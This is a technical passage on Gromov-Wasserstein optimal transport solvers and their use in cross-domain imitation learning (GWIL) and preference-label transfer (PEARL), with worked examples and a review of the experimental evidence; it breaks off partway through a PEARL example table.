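The conditional gradient method, also called Frank-Wolfe, replaces the quadratic problem with a series of ordinary transport problems. It uses the ground cost $C_\Gamma$ from the previous section, which is half the gradient of $E$. Each iteration has three steps:

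1. Compute $C_\Gamma$ from the current coupling $\Gamma$.
2. Find the coupling $\Gamma'$ with the lowest total cost under $C_\Gamma$.
3. Move to $(1-\tau)\Gamma + \tau\Gamma'$, with the $\tau$ between 0 and 1 that makes $E$ smallest. Along this line $E$ is a quadratic function of $\tau$, so a formula gives the answer.

The method stops when $\Gamma'$ is no cheaper than $\Gamma$ under $C_\Gamma$.

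Computed from its definition, each of the $nm$ entries of $C_\Gamma$ is a sum of $nm$ terms, which takes about $n^2m^2$ operations in total. Expanding the square avoids most of this work:

$$C_\Gamma = C_{XY} - 2\,D_X\,\Gamma\,D_Y^{\top}.$$

Much of the literature writes the cost matrix as $C = C_{st} - 2\,C_s T C_t'$. The entry of $C_{st}$ for $x_i$ and $y_j$ is the mean squared distance from $x_i$ to the source points plus the mean squared distance from $y_j$ to the target points, both weighted by the marginals. $C_{st}$ never changes, so the solver computes it once. The two matrix products take $n^2m$ and $nm^2$ operations. For a 1,000-step demonstration and an 800-step episode, the work falls from $n^2m^2 = 6.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations to $1.44 \times 10^9$, a factor of more than 400.

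Take the source points 0, 1 and 3 and the target points 10, 12 and 13, and start from the uniform table with 1/9 in every cell. Each entry of $D_X\Gamma D_Y^\top$ is then a source point's mean distance to its own set times a target point's mean distance to its own set. Counting each point's zero distance to itself, these means are 4/3, 1 and 5/3 for the source and 5/3, 1 and 4/3 for the target. The first cost table is:

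| | 10 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29/9 | 21/9 | 28/9 |
| 1 | 24/9 | 12/9 | 21/9 |
| 3 | 28/9 | 24/9 | 29/9 |

The fixed part $C_{XY}$ adds the same total to every coupling, so the transport problem is to maximize the sum of products of mean distances. The solution pairs the means in order of size, largest with largest. This sends 3 to 10, 0 to 13 and 1 to 12, which is the correct, reversed match. Along the line from the uniform table to this match, $E = (72 - 8\tau - 64\tau^2)/27$. This falls to 0 at $\tau = 1$, so the solver takes the full step. In the second iteration, the match is optimal for the costs computed from it, and the solver stops.

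The full step is always best when the distances are conditionally negative definite, as Euclidean distances are. $E$ is then concave along the line from the current coupling to the one the transport solver returns, and it decreases at the start of that line, so its lowest point is at the far end. If the solver returns corners of the set of couplings, each step moves to another corner and lowers $E$. There are finitely many corners, so the method must stop.

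The solver can stop at the wrong coupling. In this example, each of the six one-to-one matches is the lowest-cost coupling under the cost table computed from it, so a solver started at any of them never moves. Their GW costs are 0, 4/9, 4/9, 4/3, 4/3 and 16/9. Starting from random one-to-one matches would therefore be no better than scoring matches at random. Soft starting tables are more useful, but the uniform one succeeds here only narrowly, because under the first cost table the reversed match totals 68/27 and the order-preserving match 70/27. If the start contains slightly more than 1/52 of the order-preserving match and is otherwise uniform, the first step leads to that match and the solver stays there.

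### The entropic solver

Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon proposed the other standard solver in 2016. It minimises

$$E(\Gamma) + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\log\frac{\Gamma_{ij}}{p_i q_j},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the weights of the source and target points. The added term is zero for the uninformative table $p_iq_j$ and grows as the coupling becomes more specific. The number $\varepsilon$ sets its strength. Starting from $\Gamma_{ij} = p_iq_j$, the solver repeats these steps:

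1. Compute $C_\Gamma$ with the formula above.
2. Form the table $K_{ij} = p_iq_j\exp(-2C_\Gamma(x_i,y_j)/\varepsilon)$, which has large entries where matching is cheap.
3. Rescale the rows of $K$ to their correct sums, then the columns, then the rows again, until both are right. This is Sinkhorn's algorithm.
4. Use the result as the new $\Gamma$.

The rescaling avoids solving the transport problem exactly. In *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods*, Marks, Rioux and Passeggeri (2026) say it takes about $N^2\log N$ operations for $N$ points, compared with $N^3\log N$ for an exact solver. They also say the 2016 algorithm is still the most popular in practice.

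On the three-point example with $\varepsilon = 1$, points 1 and 3 each send 48% of their weight to their correct partners after the first pass, and point 0 sends 35%. Repeating the steps sharpens the table, because a better coupling produces more distinct costs. Almost all of point 3's weight ends up at 10, but points 0 and 1 still each send 18% of their weight to the other's partner. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the final error is about two parts in a billion. With $\varepsilon = 10$, every source point still sends between 31% and 36% of its weight to each target point, so the table is almost uninformative.

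The error falls this quickly because the objective is concave. Marks and colleagues cite a theorem that the regularised solutions approach the true ones exponentially fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks if the objective is concave, but that the error may shrink only in proportion to $\varepsilon$ if it is not.

The effect of $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the distances. Changing the source's unit from metres to centimetres multiplies its distances by 100, which leaves the unregularised coupling unchanged but has the same effect on the regularised one as dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100. Published versions of the algorithm also differ. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* includes the factor 2 in step 2, while *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2022) omits it, so the same $\varepsilon$ can produce different amounts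 of blur. Zhu and colleagues list badly scaled entropic regularisation among the choices that determine whether a transport method works in reinforcement learning.

Making $\varepsilon$ very small also causes numerical underflow. The largest entry in the earlier cost table for the reversed match was 19/3. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the corresponding exponential is about $e^{-1267}$, which rounds to zero in double precision, so careful implementations work with logarithms.

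The solver may also fail to converge. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026) explain in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* that the solver's loop is a form of gradient descent with step size $1/\varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$ means large steps, so the solver can jump back and forth between two couplings. They prove that this cannot happen when both distances are conditionally negative definite, because every pass then lowers the regularised objective. Euclidean distances between robot states meet this condition, but distances that count moves in a maze may not.

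Marks and colleagues reproduced the failure with two clouds of 15 points. They ran the solver with squared distances and with sixth powers of distances, which are not conditionally negative definite, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It alternated between two couplings with sixth powers at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and converged in the other three cases. To fix this, they average each new coupling with the previous one, which turns the algorithm into a conditional gradient method for the regularised objective. They prove convergence for any cost, even when Sinkhorn's algorithm stops early. But the step sizes in the proof were too small to be practical in their main tests, so they used fixed averaging weights instead.

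On the hardest main test, which matched a Gaussian cloud to a ring, the original solver converged in none of 10 runs. A version that averages the old and new couplings equally converged in 9, taking 4.7 seconds on average. A second method, which solves a harder problem at each step, converged in all 10 but took 106 seconds. On a test with squared Euclidean distances, all three converged every time, and the original was the fastest, at 3.7 seconds against 7.7 for the averaged version. Averaging is therefore worth the extra time mainly for unusual distances. "Convergence" here means reaching a point where the solver can stop, which need not be the best coupling.

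### Choosing a start

When a solver starts from the uniform coupling, its first step can use only each point's mean distance to the others. If these means are all equal in one setting, every coupling has the same total cost under the first cost table, whatever the other setting looks like. This is true of equally spaced points on a circle and roughly true of the states of a robot repeating a steady gait. The entropic solver then keeps returning the uniform coupling, though rounding errors may eventually push it towards some match. In conditional gradient, all couplings tie, so the order in which the data list the points may decide the result. If the distances are conditionally negative definite, the uniform coupling is in this case the worst one, because a concave function that is flat at a point has its maximum there.

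The solver can stop at a local minimum, so the usual approach is to run it from many random couplings and keep the result with the lowest cost. Houry and colleagues tried this on two poses of a human figure, one with raised arms and one running. From 500 random starts they found 25 different local minima, most of which swapped body parts. 82% of the starts reached one of the eight best minima. The lowest-cost minimum was the correct match, and more starts reached it than any other.

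This is encouraging for restarts, but their chance of success depends on the problem. If one start in ten leads to the best coupling, 44 independent starts find it with 99% probability. If only one in a thousand does, the probability falls to about 4%. The output doesn't show whether the best coupling was found, unless the cost is zero, which proves a match optimal because $E$ cannot be negative. For a larger pair of shapes, Houry and colleagues avoided the search by building the start from five pairs of landmarks they specified, at the top of the head and the ends of the limbs.

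### Global guarantees and large problems

Semidefinite relaxations can prove that a coupling is globally optimal. They replace every product $\Gamma_{ij}\Gamma_{kl}$ with a separate unknown, which makes the objective linear. They then require the table of these unknowns to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every table of true products satisfies. The solution gives a lower bound on $E$, and if its entries are the products of a coupling's entries, that coupling is globally optimal. Soh reports that these methods often find such a coupling and certify it, but require much more computation than local solvers. In the basic version, the table has 81 entries for three points on each side, and $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ for a 1,000-step demonstration and an 800-step episode. The related moment-SOS hierarchy can compute the optimal value without depending on how finely one samples the spaces,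 but recovering the coupling from it is often difficult.

Other work makes local solvers faster. When a distance table has low rank, it is a product of two thin matrices, and multiplying by each in turn reduces the work per pass from cubic to quadratic. Squared Euclidean distances in $d$ dimensions have rank at most $d+2$. Some faster methods force the coupling itself to have low rank, but Houry and colleagues found that this badly degraded their matches. A one-to-one match of $n$ equally weighted points has rank $n$, so a low-rank coupling cannot represent it.

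Their own method uses Dumont and colleagues' formula for squared distances, in which the ground cost depends on the coupling only through the matrix $M$. For a pendulum with three coordinates and a cartpole with five, $M$ has only 15 entries. The solver alternates between computing a regularised coupling from $M$ and recomputing $M$ from that coupling. For unsquared Euclidean distances, it first represents the points in each setting with about 20 features, chosen so that squared distances in feature space approximate the original distances. A multiscale version runs the early passes on a small sample of the points.

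Houry and colleagues timed these solvers on pairs of three-dimensional shapes, using a laptop with 4 GB of graphics memory:

| Points per shape | Entropic solver of 2016 | Low-rank distances | Alternating solver | Multiscale version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 81 s | 15 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| 10,000 | 426 s | 45 s | 21 s | 5 s |
| 25,000 | out of memory | 54 s | 21 s | 10 s |
| 100,000 | out of memory | 2,444 s | 891 s | 196 s |
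| 177,000 | out of memory | over 1 h | over 1 h | 355 s |

On problems that several solvers finished, they usually reached similar costs, so the faster ones did not give noticeably worse couplings. But all of them are local methods and may miss the global optimum.

If the time grows with the cube of the number of points, a robot trajectory of 1,000 steps should take a little over one second, based on the 81 seconds for 4,000 points. An imitation learner that needs a new coupling after every episode would then spend about three and a half hours computing couplings over 10,000 episodes, or almost three days with twenty restarts per episode. Preference transfer on recorded data needs much less computation. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) treats each recorded trajectory segment as a single point and matches two fixed collections of segments, so each pair of tasks needs only one coupling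 and many restarts are practical.

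## Turning the coupling into a reward for imitation

Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL) trains an agent with rewards computed from a GW coupling. Fickinger and colleagues released it in 2021 and presented it at ICLR in 2022. It needs one demonstration from the source setting, a distance within each setting, and an agent that can practise in the target setting, but no proxy tasks, paired states or reward from the environment.

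### From coupling to reward

The agent can't follow the gradient of the GW distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, because that would mean differentiating through the environment's transition rule, which the agent usually doesn't know. GWIL therefore converts the distance into a reward for each step, and the agent maximizes that reward with reinforcement learning.

Let $x_i$ be the steps of the demonstration, $y_j$ the steps of the agent's latest episode, and $\Gamma$ the coupling between them. The reward for step $y_j$ is

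$$r(y_j) = -\sum_i C_\Gamma(x_i,y_j)\,\Gamma_{ij} = -\sum_{i,k}\sum_l \big(d_X(x_i,x_k)-d_Y(y_j,y_l)\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}.$$

Same-space methods use the same rule, but with a fixed ground cost instead of the cost $C_\Gamma$ generated by the coupling. A step gets a low reward if its distances to the agent's other steps differ from the distances between the matching expert steps. The rewards of an episode sum to $-E(\Gamma)$, which is minus the squared GW distance if the coupling is optimal.

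The formal definition also divides each reward by the weight of $y_j$ to give a reward per visit. In an episode of $T$ steps each weight is $1/T$, so dividing by it multiplies every reward by $T$. Fickinger and colleagues drop this factor because it is the same for every step. Dropping it doesn't change the ranking of the steps, but it makes the rewards in a 1,000-step episode 1,000 times smaller, which matters because the learning algorithm adds its own bonus to the reward.

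Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs one episode with its current policy and records its states and actions.
2. A conditional gradient solver computes a coupling between the episode and the demonstration.
3. The formula above gives every step of the episode a reward.
4. Soft actor-critic updates the agent.

Soft actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. A critic network estimates how much reward will follow an action, and an actor network learns to choose actions with high estimates. The agent also receives a bonus for random behaviour, which keeps it exploring. The algorithm normally reuses steps from old episodes, but in GWIL the rewards for those steps come from outdated couplings, so the same state-action pair can appear in the data with conflicting rewards.

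### A tie between two matches

Suppose the expert moves along a line through positions 0, 1 and 3, speeding up as it goes, and the agent moves through 0, 1 and 2 at a steady pace. Every position has weight 1/3. We ignore actions to keep the arithmetic short.

The order-preserving match sends 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 3 to 2. It pairs the expert's distances of 1, 2 and 3 with agent distances of 1, 1 and 2, so the squared differences are 0, 1 and 1. Each counts twice with weight 1/9, which gives a cost of 4/9. The reversed match sends 0 to 2, 1 to 1 and 3 to 0, and also costs 4/9. The other four one-to-one matches cost more, either 8/9 or 12/9.

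They lead to different rewards:

| Agent's position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the order-preserving match | −1/9 | −1/9 | −2/9 |
| Reward from the reversed match | −2/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |

In both cases, the largest penalty goes to the agent's position that is matched to the expert's position 3. Under the order-preserving match, this is the agent's last position, and the agent can remove the whole penalty by ending at 3 instead of 2. Under the reversed match, it is the agent's first position, and the agent could remove the penalty by starting at −1. If the agent has to start at 0, it can get the same distances by moving through 0, 2 and 3. Its GW cost would then be 0, even though it would slow down where the expert sped up.

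A small random change in the agent's path is enough to break the tie. If exploration takes the agent to 2.1 at the end of its path, the order-preserving match has a cost of 0.36 and the reversed match 0.40, so the solver should choose the order-preserving one. If the middle position drifts from 1 to 1.1 instead, the reversed match has the lower cost, 0.40 against 0.49. The agent is then rewarded for changes that improve the chosen match, so the first few episodes can determine which behaviour it learns. Such ties come from symmetries in the distances, and time-aware variants of the method can remove those that depend on the order of events.

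### What the theorem guarantees

The main theoretical result of Fickinger and colleagues, their Theorem 1, gives conditions under which minimising the GW distance leads to good behaviour. It assumes a distance-preserving, one-to-one map $\varphi$ from the expert's states onto the agent's states, and another, $\psi$, from the expert's actions onto the agent's actions. For all states and actions, the maps must also satisfy

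$$R_E(s,a) = R_A(\varphi(s),\psi(a)),$$
$$P_E(s' \mid s,a) = P_A(\varphi(s') \mid \varphi(s),\psi(a)),$$
$$p_E(s) = p_A(\varphi(s)),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $P$ the transition rule and $p$ the distribution over starting states, with $E$ for the expert's setting and $A$ for the agent's. Both settings use the same discount factor. The target setting is then an exact copy of the source setting, with the states and actions relabelled. This is much stricter than the definition of alignable settings that Kim and colleagues used in 2019, which lets the map merge states.

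Now take an optimal expert policy, and let $\pi_{GW}$ be an agent policy with the smallest possible GW distance to it. The theorem concludes that $\pi_{GW}$ is isometric to an optimal policy in the agent's setting. The proof has five steps:

1. Use the maps to copy the expert's occupancy measure into the agent's setting, so that $(\varphi(s),\psi(a))$ gets the weight that $(s,a)$ had.
2. Check that some agent policy really produces this distribution. An occupancy measure has to obey a balance equation, which Zhu and colleagues compare to a conservation law: the weight of a state is $1-\gamma$ times its starting probability, plus $\gamma$ times the weight flowing in from other states. The copied distribution obeys it, because the maps preserve the transitions and the starting distribution. Dividing the weight of each state-action pair by the total weight of its state gives the policy.
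3. Show that this policy is optimal. It earns the same return as the expert, because the maps preserve rewards. If a better agent policy existed, the inverse maps would turn it into a better expert policy, which is impossible.
4. Note that the maps preserve distances and weights, so the copied policy has a GW distance of 0 from the expert. The smallest possible distance is therefore 0, and $\pi_{GW}$ also attains it.
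5. Apply the triangle inequality. Since $\pi_{GW}$ and the copied policy are both at distance 0 from the expert, they are at distance 0 from each other, which makes them isometric.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent's behaviour under $\pi_{GW}$ has the same shape as an optimal policy, not that $\pi_{GW}$ is optimal. In one counterexample, the expert and the agent have the same body and move in the same corridor, infinite in both directions, where each step to the right earns 1 and each step to the left loses 1. All the theorem's conditions hold, with identity maps. The expert always moves right and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, earns a return of 10. An agent that always moves left visits states with the same distances and weights, so its GW distance to the expert is also 0, but its return is −10, the worst possible.

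The theorem's conditions are hard to meet or check. No distance-preserving map takes a three-dimensional region onto a five-dimensional one under Euclidean distances, so the theorem does not cover imitation of a pendulum expert by a cartpole agent. The condition on rewards involves the agent's true reward function, which the method is supposed to do without. $\pi_{GW}$ is an exact minimizer over all policies, whereas GWIL uses a local solver and a learning algorithm, both of which may stop before reaching that minimum.

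The theorem also takes the distances as given. Jiang, Tavakoli and Zhao (2022), in *Hitting time for Markov decision process*, object that it isn't clear how to define a distance between actions, and argue that a distance should reflect something about the decision process. (They had pointed out errors in an early version of the GWIL paper, but withdrew those criticisms after the errors were corrected.) They propose using the hitting time, which is the expected number of steps the agent takes to first reach one state-action pair from another. To keep it finite, they let the process jump back to its starting distribution with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step.

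Hitting times depend on direction. Suppose an agent moves from A to B to C and then stays at C, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Getting from A to C takes about 2.3 steps on average, because a restart occasionally interrupts the trip, while getting from C to A takes 10, because only a restart leads back. Jiang and colleagues prove that the GW construction still gives a true distance between decision processes when it uses hitting times, provided that processes with the same hitting times and weights count as the same. In the earlier example, hitting times would break the tie between the two matches. The expert and the agent each take one step from one position to the next, so the order-preserving match fits exactly, while the reversed match pairs quick forward trips with slow backward ones. Hitting times would not distinguish speeding up from moving steadily, because they count steps and not distances.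 They would not distinguish moving left from moving right in the corridor either, since both take the same number of steps. The paper is purely theoretical and does not train an agent with this distance.

### Does maximising the reward minimise the distance?

Theorem 1 is about policies with the smallest GW distance. Fickinger and colleagues connect it to the reward with Proposition 2, which states that an agent trained with the GW reward minimises its GW distance to the expert. In the proof, they cite a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes for the fact that a policy's expected return is the average of the reward under its occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$. The formal definition divides each reward by the weight of its state-action pair, so the weights cancel in this average and leave $-E(\Gamma)$.

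That link is standard for a fixed reward function. But the GW reward changes as the agent updates its policy, because the reward depends on the coupling, which depends on the policy's occupancy measure.

The proposition is true if we compare policies by scoring each one with the rewards from its own coupling. But then it follows from the cancellation of the weights alone, without any theorem about optimal policies. A reinforcement learning update instead holds the rewards fixed and changes the policy. A result about fixed rewards shows only that the new policy does well under the old rewards, and doing well under them can increase the GW distance.

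The three-position example goes wrong in this way. The order-preserving match gives positions 0, 1 and 2 the rewards −1/9, −1/9 and −2/9. With these rewards fixed, the agent gains by spending less time at 2. Moving 0.01 of its weight from 2 to 1 raises the best GW cost from 0.444 to 0.478. Moving all the weight at 2, so that the agent visits 0 once and 1 twice, raises the cost to 4/3. Staying at 1 for the whole episode achieves the highest reward available under the old coupling, but raises the GW cost to 28/9, seven times its original value.

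This happens because the expert's position 3 must still be matched to something. Position 2 was a poor match, with a ground cost of 2/3, but position 1 is worse, with a ground cost of 3. The reward is based on the current cost of each agent step and leaves out the cost of matching the expert's weight elsewhere if the agent stopped making that step. Smaller updates don't help, since even the smallest shift of weight from position 2 towards the other two positions increases the distance.

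In practice the training loop can work better than this, because it computes a new coupling for each episode. When exploration takes the agent to 2.1 instead of 2, the reward for its last position rises from −0.22 to −0.18 and the total for the episode from −0.44 to −0.36. At 3, all the rewards are 0. Comparing episodes therefore favours the right change in behaviour, even when comparing steps within an episode doesn't. An algorithm that reinforced whole episodes according to their total reward would, on average, reduce the expected cost of an episode. Soft actor-critic has no such guarantee, because it learns from individual steps and discounts later ones. The proposition therefore doesn't prove that the training loop converges to a policy with the smallest GW distance, though it may still do so on many tasks.

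A policy can also differ from the expert even when each of its episodes matches the demonstration. Suppose the expert visits 0 and 1, and the agent starts each episode at 0 and moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every episode matches the demonstration exactly, so the agent always gets the maximum reward of 0. But the agent's policy visits three positions, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its squared GW distance to the expert is 0.5. The policy is therefore perfect under the training loop as described, but not under Theorem 1.

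### The experiments of 2021

Fickinger and colleagues tested GWIL on three simulated transfers. They used one demonstration for each and Euclidean distances within each setting.

In the first test, a point moves through a maze, and the agent's maze is a mirror image of the expert's. Reflecting positions and actions satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1. Fickinger and colleagues also argue that, in a maze of this shape, any policy isometric to an optimal policy is itself optimal, so the weakness of the theorem does not matter here. GWIL learned an optimal route. But both settings have the same number of dimensions and the same dynamics, so the test mainly confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

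The transfer from pendulum to cartpole is harder, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. The agent learned to swing the pole up and balance it. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023) later pointed out in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* that the agent with the published score of about 600 out of 1,000 had also received a sparse reward from the task, which is given only in a few states, such as those with the pole nearly upright. In their tests, GWIL did poorly with the imitation reward alone.

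A motionless pole stays near one point in state space whether it is hanging or balanced, so internal distances hardly distinguish the two cases. A sparse task reward does, since only the balanced pole receives it. With both rewards, the GW term may have helped the agent explore while the task reward determined which of several similar motions it preferred. That would be useful, because sparse rewards are hard to learn from on their own, but it is reward shaping rather than imitation from a demonstration alone.

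In the third transfer, the expert was a simulated cheetah with a horizontal body, and the agent was an upright, two-legged walker. The walker learned to run, and Fickinger and colleagues say its gait resembled the cheetah's. But it ran forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. They describe the two gaits as the two members of the optimal policy's isometry class, of which only the forward one is optimal. The corridor example has the same ambiguity. Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply to these two bodies, but it predicts this kind of error.

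Fickinger and colleagues do not report success rates for these transfers or how often the walker ran backwards, and they do not compare GWIL with another cross-domain method. The frequency of backward runs matters in practice. If each direction came up half the time, five training runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one forward run, and a person could provide the small amount of supervision needed by watching the results and keeping a good one. If only one run in twenty went forwards, the chance would fall to 23%. In either case, the method still needs a person or a reward to choose between runs.

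### Comparisons by other groups

*Learn what matters* (Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques, 2022) used GWIL as a baseline for its own method, UDIL. The three simulated robots were a one-legged hopper, the walker and a halfcheetah (another version of the running cheetah). Each learned from demonstrations by another and was scored on how far forward it moved.

UDIL learns an explicit map without proxy tasks. It first looks for the coordinates of the expert's state that matter for the task. To find them, it shuffles the demonstration into random pairs of states and measures how well each coordinate distinguishes real transitions from shuffled ones. For all three robots, the horizontal position of the torso scored highest, followed by its height. UDIL then trains a policy and a map from the learner's states to these few coordinates, so that a classifier can't tell the policy's mapped transitions from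 the expert's.

With UDIL, the hopper and the walker covered about 50% of the distance they covered when trained on their true rewards, and the halfcheetah about 13%. Franzmeyer and colleagues show GWIL's results only as curves, which were consistently below UDIL's. They tried several settings and found GWIL's results "highly stochastic", which they attribute to the properties of the GW distance. UDIL also did much better than GWIL when both had only one demonstration.

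The score can understate how well GWIL learned to run, because an agent that runs 10 metres backwards gets −10. If half the runs go 10 metres forwards and half go 10 metres backwards, the average is 0, the same as for an agent that never learned to move. Results that vary a lot between seeds could mean that GWIL often failed to learn a gait, or that it learned one and ran the wrong way. Both are failures for someone who needs a robot to go forwards, but an average curve can't distinguish them.

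UDIL may have the same problem. Its map from the learner's states is affine, so it can rescale, mix and shift coordinates, and can also reverse the sign of the horizontal position. The objective as stated does not rule out a backward run. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge more generally that cross-domain imitation is under-defined. In their example, a humanoid imitating a cheetah could reasonably crawl like the cheetah or walk in the same direction. They also found that performance and reliability generally fell when UDIL kept more of the expert's coordinates. GWIL with a Euclidean distance keeps all of them, so part of the difference between the methods may come from the choice of coordinates rather than the coupling.

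Franzmeyer and colleagues also criticize GWIL for assuming Euclidean spaces and for becoming intractable with longer demonstrations. The first criticism applies to the experiments but not to the method, which accepts any distance. The second is stronger. If each demonstration and the episode have 1,000 steps, using ten demonstrations instead of one multiplies the computation in each pass of the solver by about 55. The faster solvers of 2026 would reduce this computation, but they don't make the result less random.

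Choi and colleagues compared GWIL with D3IL, their method for learning from images of another robot. D3IL trains networks to separate an image's information about the robot from its information about the behaviour, and rewards the agent when a classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. D3IL and two older image-based methods received only images of the demonstrations, whereas GWIL received the exact states and actions. But D3IL also had recordings of random behaviour from both settings, which GWIL doesn't use.

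Over five seeds per task, D3IL scored higher than all the baselines on changes of colour and camera angle, on robots with more or fewer joints, on a halfcheetah with locked feet, and on transfers between pendulum and cartpole. On the pendulum and cartpole transfers, it still scored lower than an agent trained on the true rewards. The hardest test was a U-shaped maze, in which a four-legged robot had to learn from demonstrations by a simple moving point. Soft actor-critic could not solve the maze even with the true reward. D3IL's agent reached the goal after about a million steps, while the baselines' agents never reached it.

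The tasks that changed colour or camera angle are the most informative about GWIL. Repainting a pole or moving a camera changes the images but not the robot's states, actions or dynamics. GWIL received states and actions, so its source and target settings in these tasks were identical, and the conditions of Theorem 1 held exactly. It still lost by a large margin, so a difference between bodies can't explain the result.

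One possible cause is that GW matching hardly rewards an agent for lasting longer. An expert balancing a pole stays close to a single state for the whole demonstration, so the distances between its steps are small. They are also small for an agent whose pole stays near upright for 20 steps before the episode ends. Since the weights of each trajectory add up to 1, the short episode can match almost as well as a long one. The difficulty is different in the reacher tasks, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, because an arm that makes the same motion in mirror image misses the target. Choi and colleagues don't test these explanations, and some of GWIL's poor results could also come from its settings or the solver.

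Both comparisons come from groups promoting a rival method, and both present GWIL's results as curves without a table of final scores. But the groups used different tasks and rival methods, and both found GWIL's reward unreliable on its own. This is fairly strong evidence against using that reward in its original form as the only training signal.

### After GWIL

Some later work on transfer between robots has gone back to proxy tasks. *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning* (2024) trains one policy to copy demonstrations of shared tasks in both settings. The shared training pushes states from the two settings towards a common set of features, and an extra term brings the two feature distributions closer. The method worked to some extent even without the extra term when the new task resembled the shared ones. It reportedly did better than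 methods that translate one setting into the other, especially across different robots and camera views, where an exact translation is hard to find. However, it needs demonstrations of the same tasks in both settings, a requirement that GWIL was designed to remove.

Later work in robot learning uses GW distances for other purposes. *LAST* (2026) uses the GW distance to guide the design of a tokenizer for robot policies that take images and written instructions as input. The tokenizer turns robot motions into discrete symbols, and is designed so that distances between motions fit better with distances between image and language features. *LAST* does not minimise a GW objective, so its results are not evidence about GW rewards.

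*TERRA* (2026) uses the distance to measure how well any map between two settings could work. It takes two state-action pairs to be close if they lead to similar next states and earn similar rewards. Formally, the distance between them is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions over next states, plus the difference between their rewards. The GW distance then compares these internal distances across the settings, with absolute differences in place of squares. Suppose a map from one setting to the other never makes an error larger than $\varepsilon$ in the transitions or the rewards. Under the simplest assumptions in *TERRA*, the two settings satisfy

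$$GW \le 2\varepsilon.$$

A GW distance of 0.6 would therefore mean that every such map makes an error of at least 0.3 somewhere. An engineer could use a large distance to recognize before training that two settings are too different, but a small distance does not guarantee that a good map exists.

The warning requires the true GW distance, and a local solver can only overestimate it. If a solver stops at a coupling with an objective value of 0.6 when the best possible value is 0.1, the engineer would conclude that every map has an error of at least 0.3, but the inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.05. A semidefinite relaxation would be safer because it bounds the distance from below, but it is practical only for small problems. The distance in *TERRA* also includes the rewards of both settings, so it can't replace the Euclidean distances in GWIL, where the agent has no reward of its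 own to compare.

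## Carrying human preference labels from one task to another

GWIL rewards an agent for copying the shape of a demonstrator's behaviour. Preference-based reinforcement learning needs less from people, who only watch pairs of short robot clips and pick the better one in each. A program then learns a reward function from many such choices. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at hundreds to thousands of comparisons. A new task normally needs a new set, but a coupling between an old task (the source) and the new one (the target) offers a way to reuse the old comparisons. Labels that reach the target through the coupling are called transferred labels.

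### From comparisons to a reward

The learner trains a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each state-action pair. Adding these numbers over a trajectory segment $\sigma$ gives its total reward $R(\sigma)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts two totals into the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B:

$$P(\sigma_A \succ \sigma_B) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_A)}}{e^{R(\sigma_A)} + e^{R(\sigma_B)}}.$$

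If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the model predicts a preference for A with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. A recorded choice of A adds $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ to the training loss, and a choice of B adds 1.31. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so comparisons determine which behaviour is better but not its absolute reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned rewards.

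Most experiments replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that labels the segment with the higher true task reward as preferred. Scripted labels are easy to produce, and researchers can check transferred labels against them.

### How PEARL transfers a label

PEARL, a method by Liu and colleagues, learns a reward for the target task without labels from that task. They first released it as *Zero-shot Preference Learning for Offline RL via Optimal Transport* (2023) and published it under the name PEARL in 2024. It learns offline from recorded trajectories of both tasks, and its coupling matches whole trajectories instead of single steps.

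The method first needs the distance between each pair of trajectories within the source task and within the target task. Liu and colleagues mainly use Euclidean distance, but also test cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. They group the trajectories into two clusters with k-means, which puts nearby points together. The entropic solver then starts from the uniform table and computes a GW coupling of four source and four target trajectories.

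A preference label belongs to a pair of trajectories, but the coupling $\Gamma$ matches trajectories one at a time. PEARL therefore builds a pair-matching matrix for each pair of target trajectories $u$ and $v$:

$$A^{uv}_{ik} = \Gamma_{iu}\,\Gamma_{kv}.$$

The entry is large when source trajectory $x_i$ is a strong match for $u$ and $x_k$ is a strong match for $v$. These entries are the weights in a vote over the source labels:

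$$z(u,v) = \sum_i \sum_{k \neq i} A^{uv}_{ik}\, z(x_i,x_k).$$

Let $z(x_i,x_k)$ be 1 if people preferred $x_i$ and 0 if they preferred $x_k$. As an example, suppose people ranked the four source trajectories $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$ from best to worst, and the coupling contains these two columns:

| | weight sent to $u$ | weight sent to $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (best) | 0.15 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
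| $x_3$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $x_4$ (worst) | 0 | 0.15 |

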